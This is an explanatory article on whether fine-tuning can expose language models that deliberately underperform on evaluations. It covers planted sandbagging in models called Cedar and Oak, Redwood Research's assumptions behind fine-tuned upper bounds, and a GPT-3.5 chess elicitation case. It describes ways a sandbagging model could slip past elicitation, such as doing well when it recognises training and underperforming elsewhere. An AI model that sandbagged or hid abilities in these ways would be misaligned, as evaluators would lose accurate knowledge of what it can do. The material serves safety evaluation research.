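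A jump in score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, because models that were not sandbagging also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a single example. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

Demonstrations from other tasks helped only Cedar. A worked science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, whereas training Oak on other tasks left its score there almost unchanged. Greenblatt and colleagues did find broad transfer, but the model in their experiments was also underperforming on the training tasks. Oak answered science questions more or less normally, so training on them did not push it to handle security puzzles differently.

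The investigating team also trained helpful-only versions of the models, which are meant not to refuse harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak improved, and most scores dropped. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with this method, often using training data much closer to the test. Helpful-only training works well for reducing refusals but is unreliable for fixing other kinds of underperformance.

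### Planted and natural concealment

All of these models underperformed because researchers trained them to. It is uncertain whether the results apply to a model that underperforms for another reason, and there are reasons to expect its full ability to be harder to elicit.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural cause of low scores may depend on context in complicated ways. The strong behaviour in their experiments was also unusually easy to restore, because the model had received special training in it. They therefore think their results are better evidence about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary elicitation failures, in which a model has a skill but doesn't apply it.

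Researchers tested one version of this worry on tiny models that applied chains of simple functions to a list of numbers. Unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired it through later fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

Real sandbagging could also be easier to find. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do so, and testers might see this in its chain of thought. But such a model might do well whenever it recognizes that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere, which Taylor and colleagues consider a possible weakness of fine-tuning as a remedy.

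Planted underperformance differs depending on how it was planted. Le and colleagues looked for the direction in a model's internal state that separates honest answers from deliberately bad ones. The direction in a model instructed to answer badly was almost unrelated to the direction in a model fine-tuned to do so, and a correction fitted to the first model recovered about 0% of the gap in the second. Natural sandbagging might differ from both, so methods that depend on knowing the mechanism are risky, while fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't depend on it in the same way.

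For this reason, Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning should work on many forms of underperformance. Learning not to underperform is a simple change, much like learning not to refuse, which models do from very few examples. Success on a few varied planted cases would be fairly strong evidence for the general argument. The circuit-broken models are some evidence against it, though their designers tried to make them hard to unlock.

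Researchers also can't run this kind of experiment on every ability, because they need a trusted way to bring out a hidden ability before they can check that a method has recovered it. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about abilities that no method has yet revealed.

### What a fine-tuned score assumes

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model on a dangerous task, measures it on similar tasks, and reports the result as an upper bound on what the model would do in use. Redwood Research divides the case for believing this into claims that can each be wrong:

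1. Training covers the underperformance. If the model underperforms on the test, it is also likely to underperform on the training tasks.
2. Training penalizes the underperformance, through a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalizes, and the improvement carries over to the test.

Coverage is easiest to defend when the training and test tasks are random samples from the same large pool, but a developer may have only a handful of tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is an even chance that the task isn't in the training set. If it underperforms on three, the chance that the training set includes none of them is 21/252, or about 8%. This failure occurred with Oak, which underperformed on one kind of task and wasn't helped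 by training on the others.

A developer may also keep the training and test sets different on purpose, because training on the tested task can teach the model a skill it lacked, as the tic-tac-toe results show. Training on a less similar task avoids this but may not correct the underperformance.

Demonstrations have a less obvious coverage problem, because a model may be able to tell text that someone else wrote from its own. It could then imitate the demonstrations well in training and still underperform when it writes the whole answer itself. One remedy is to mix human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it can't predict which kind comes next.

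The penalty for departing from a demonstration fails when the demonstration is worse than what the model could do, because doing something better raises the loss. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama 7B show how much ability this can leave hidden.

Even demonstrations by human experts can have the same flaw, because the best strategy for a model may be one a person wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training them to work like the experts might have made them worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding results, if graders can recognize a good result. Careful effort helps them do this, since a person can spend a week evaluating or constructing an action that takes an agent five minutes.

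**Removal** can fail when there are too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to answer badly, then fine-tuned all its weights on correct answers. With four demonstrations, its accuracy on a science test averaged 77.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. With 16, it averaged 91.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. A tester who ran the four-demonstration version once could easily have got a very low score and attributed it to the model rather than to the small number of demonstrations.

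Rare underperformance is also hard to train away. If a model does badly on one training task in a hundred, fixing this barely changes the average loss, so training may not fix it. The remaining failure has little effect on an average score, but it matters a great deal if the risk depends on whether the model can do any one of the hundred tasks.

Fine-tuning might not bring out some abilities at all. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns from its experience over a month of work, an ability that may have come from training on much shorter periods. Developers might have no workable way to train on month-long tasks directly, and so no way to correct underperformance on them. Redwood Research worries more about practical failures like this than about a model that cleverly interferes with its own training.

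### When the format of the examples matters

Removal can also fail because of how the training examples are laid out. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, a post from June 2024, describes experiments in which the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo had to choose the next move in a partly played game. In one format, the prompt gave the game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. In another, the moves alternated between the user's messages and the model's, as if the two were playing.

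Before fine-tuning, small changes in the prompt had large effects. Among prompts that nearly always produced a recognizable move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on good moves in each format largely removed the differences between prompts that gave the game as a block, and those copies often chose the same moves. The copies trained on alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves, although they had learned from the same games.

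None of the fine-tuned models performed as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting. It made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time when given an ordinary tournament record to complete. Its weights are different, so its score isn't a strict measure of what the chat model could do, but it suggests that fine-tuning didn't bring out all of the chat model's ability in any format.

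Readers objected that the post's earlier title, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, claimed too much. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trained only a small number of added parameters, and more data or full fine-tuning might have closed the gap. Chess may also be a special case, because the model had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation and might be worse at chess in any other format.

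These objections limit what the case shows about fine-tuning in general, but testers often work under the same conditions, using a provider's service and a modest amount of data. Testers can reduce the risk by fine-tuning in more than one format, including the one most likely to have been common in the pretraining data. For chess, that format is the published game record, but the best format is much harder to guess for a long task in which an agent uses tools.
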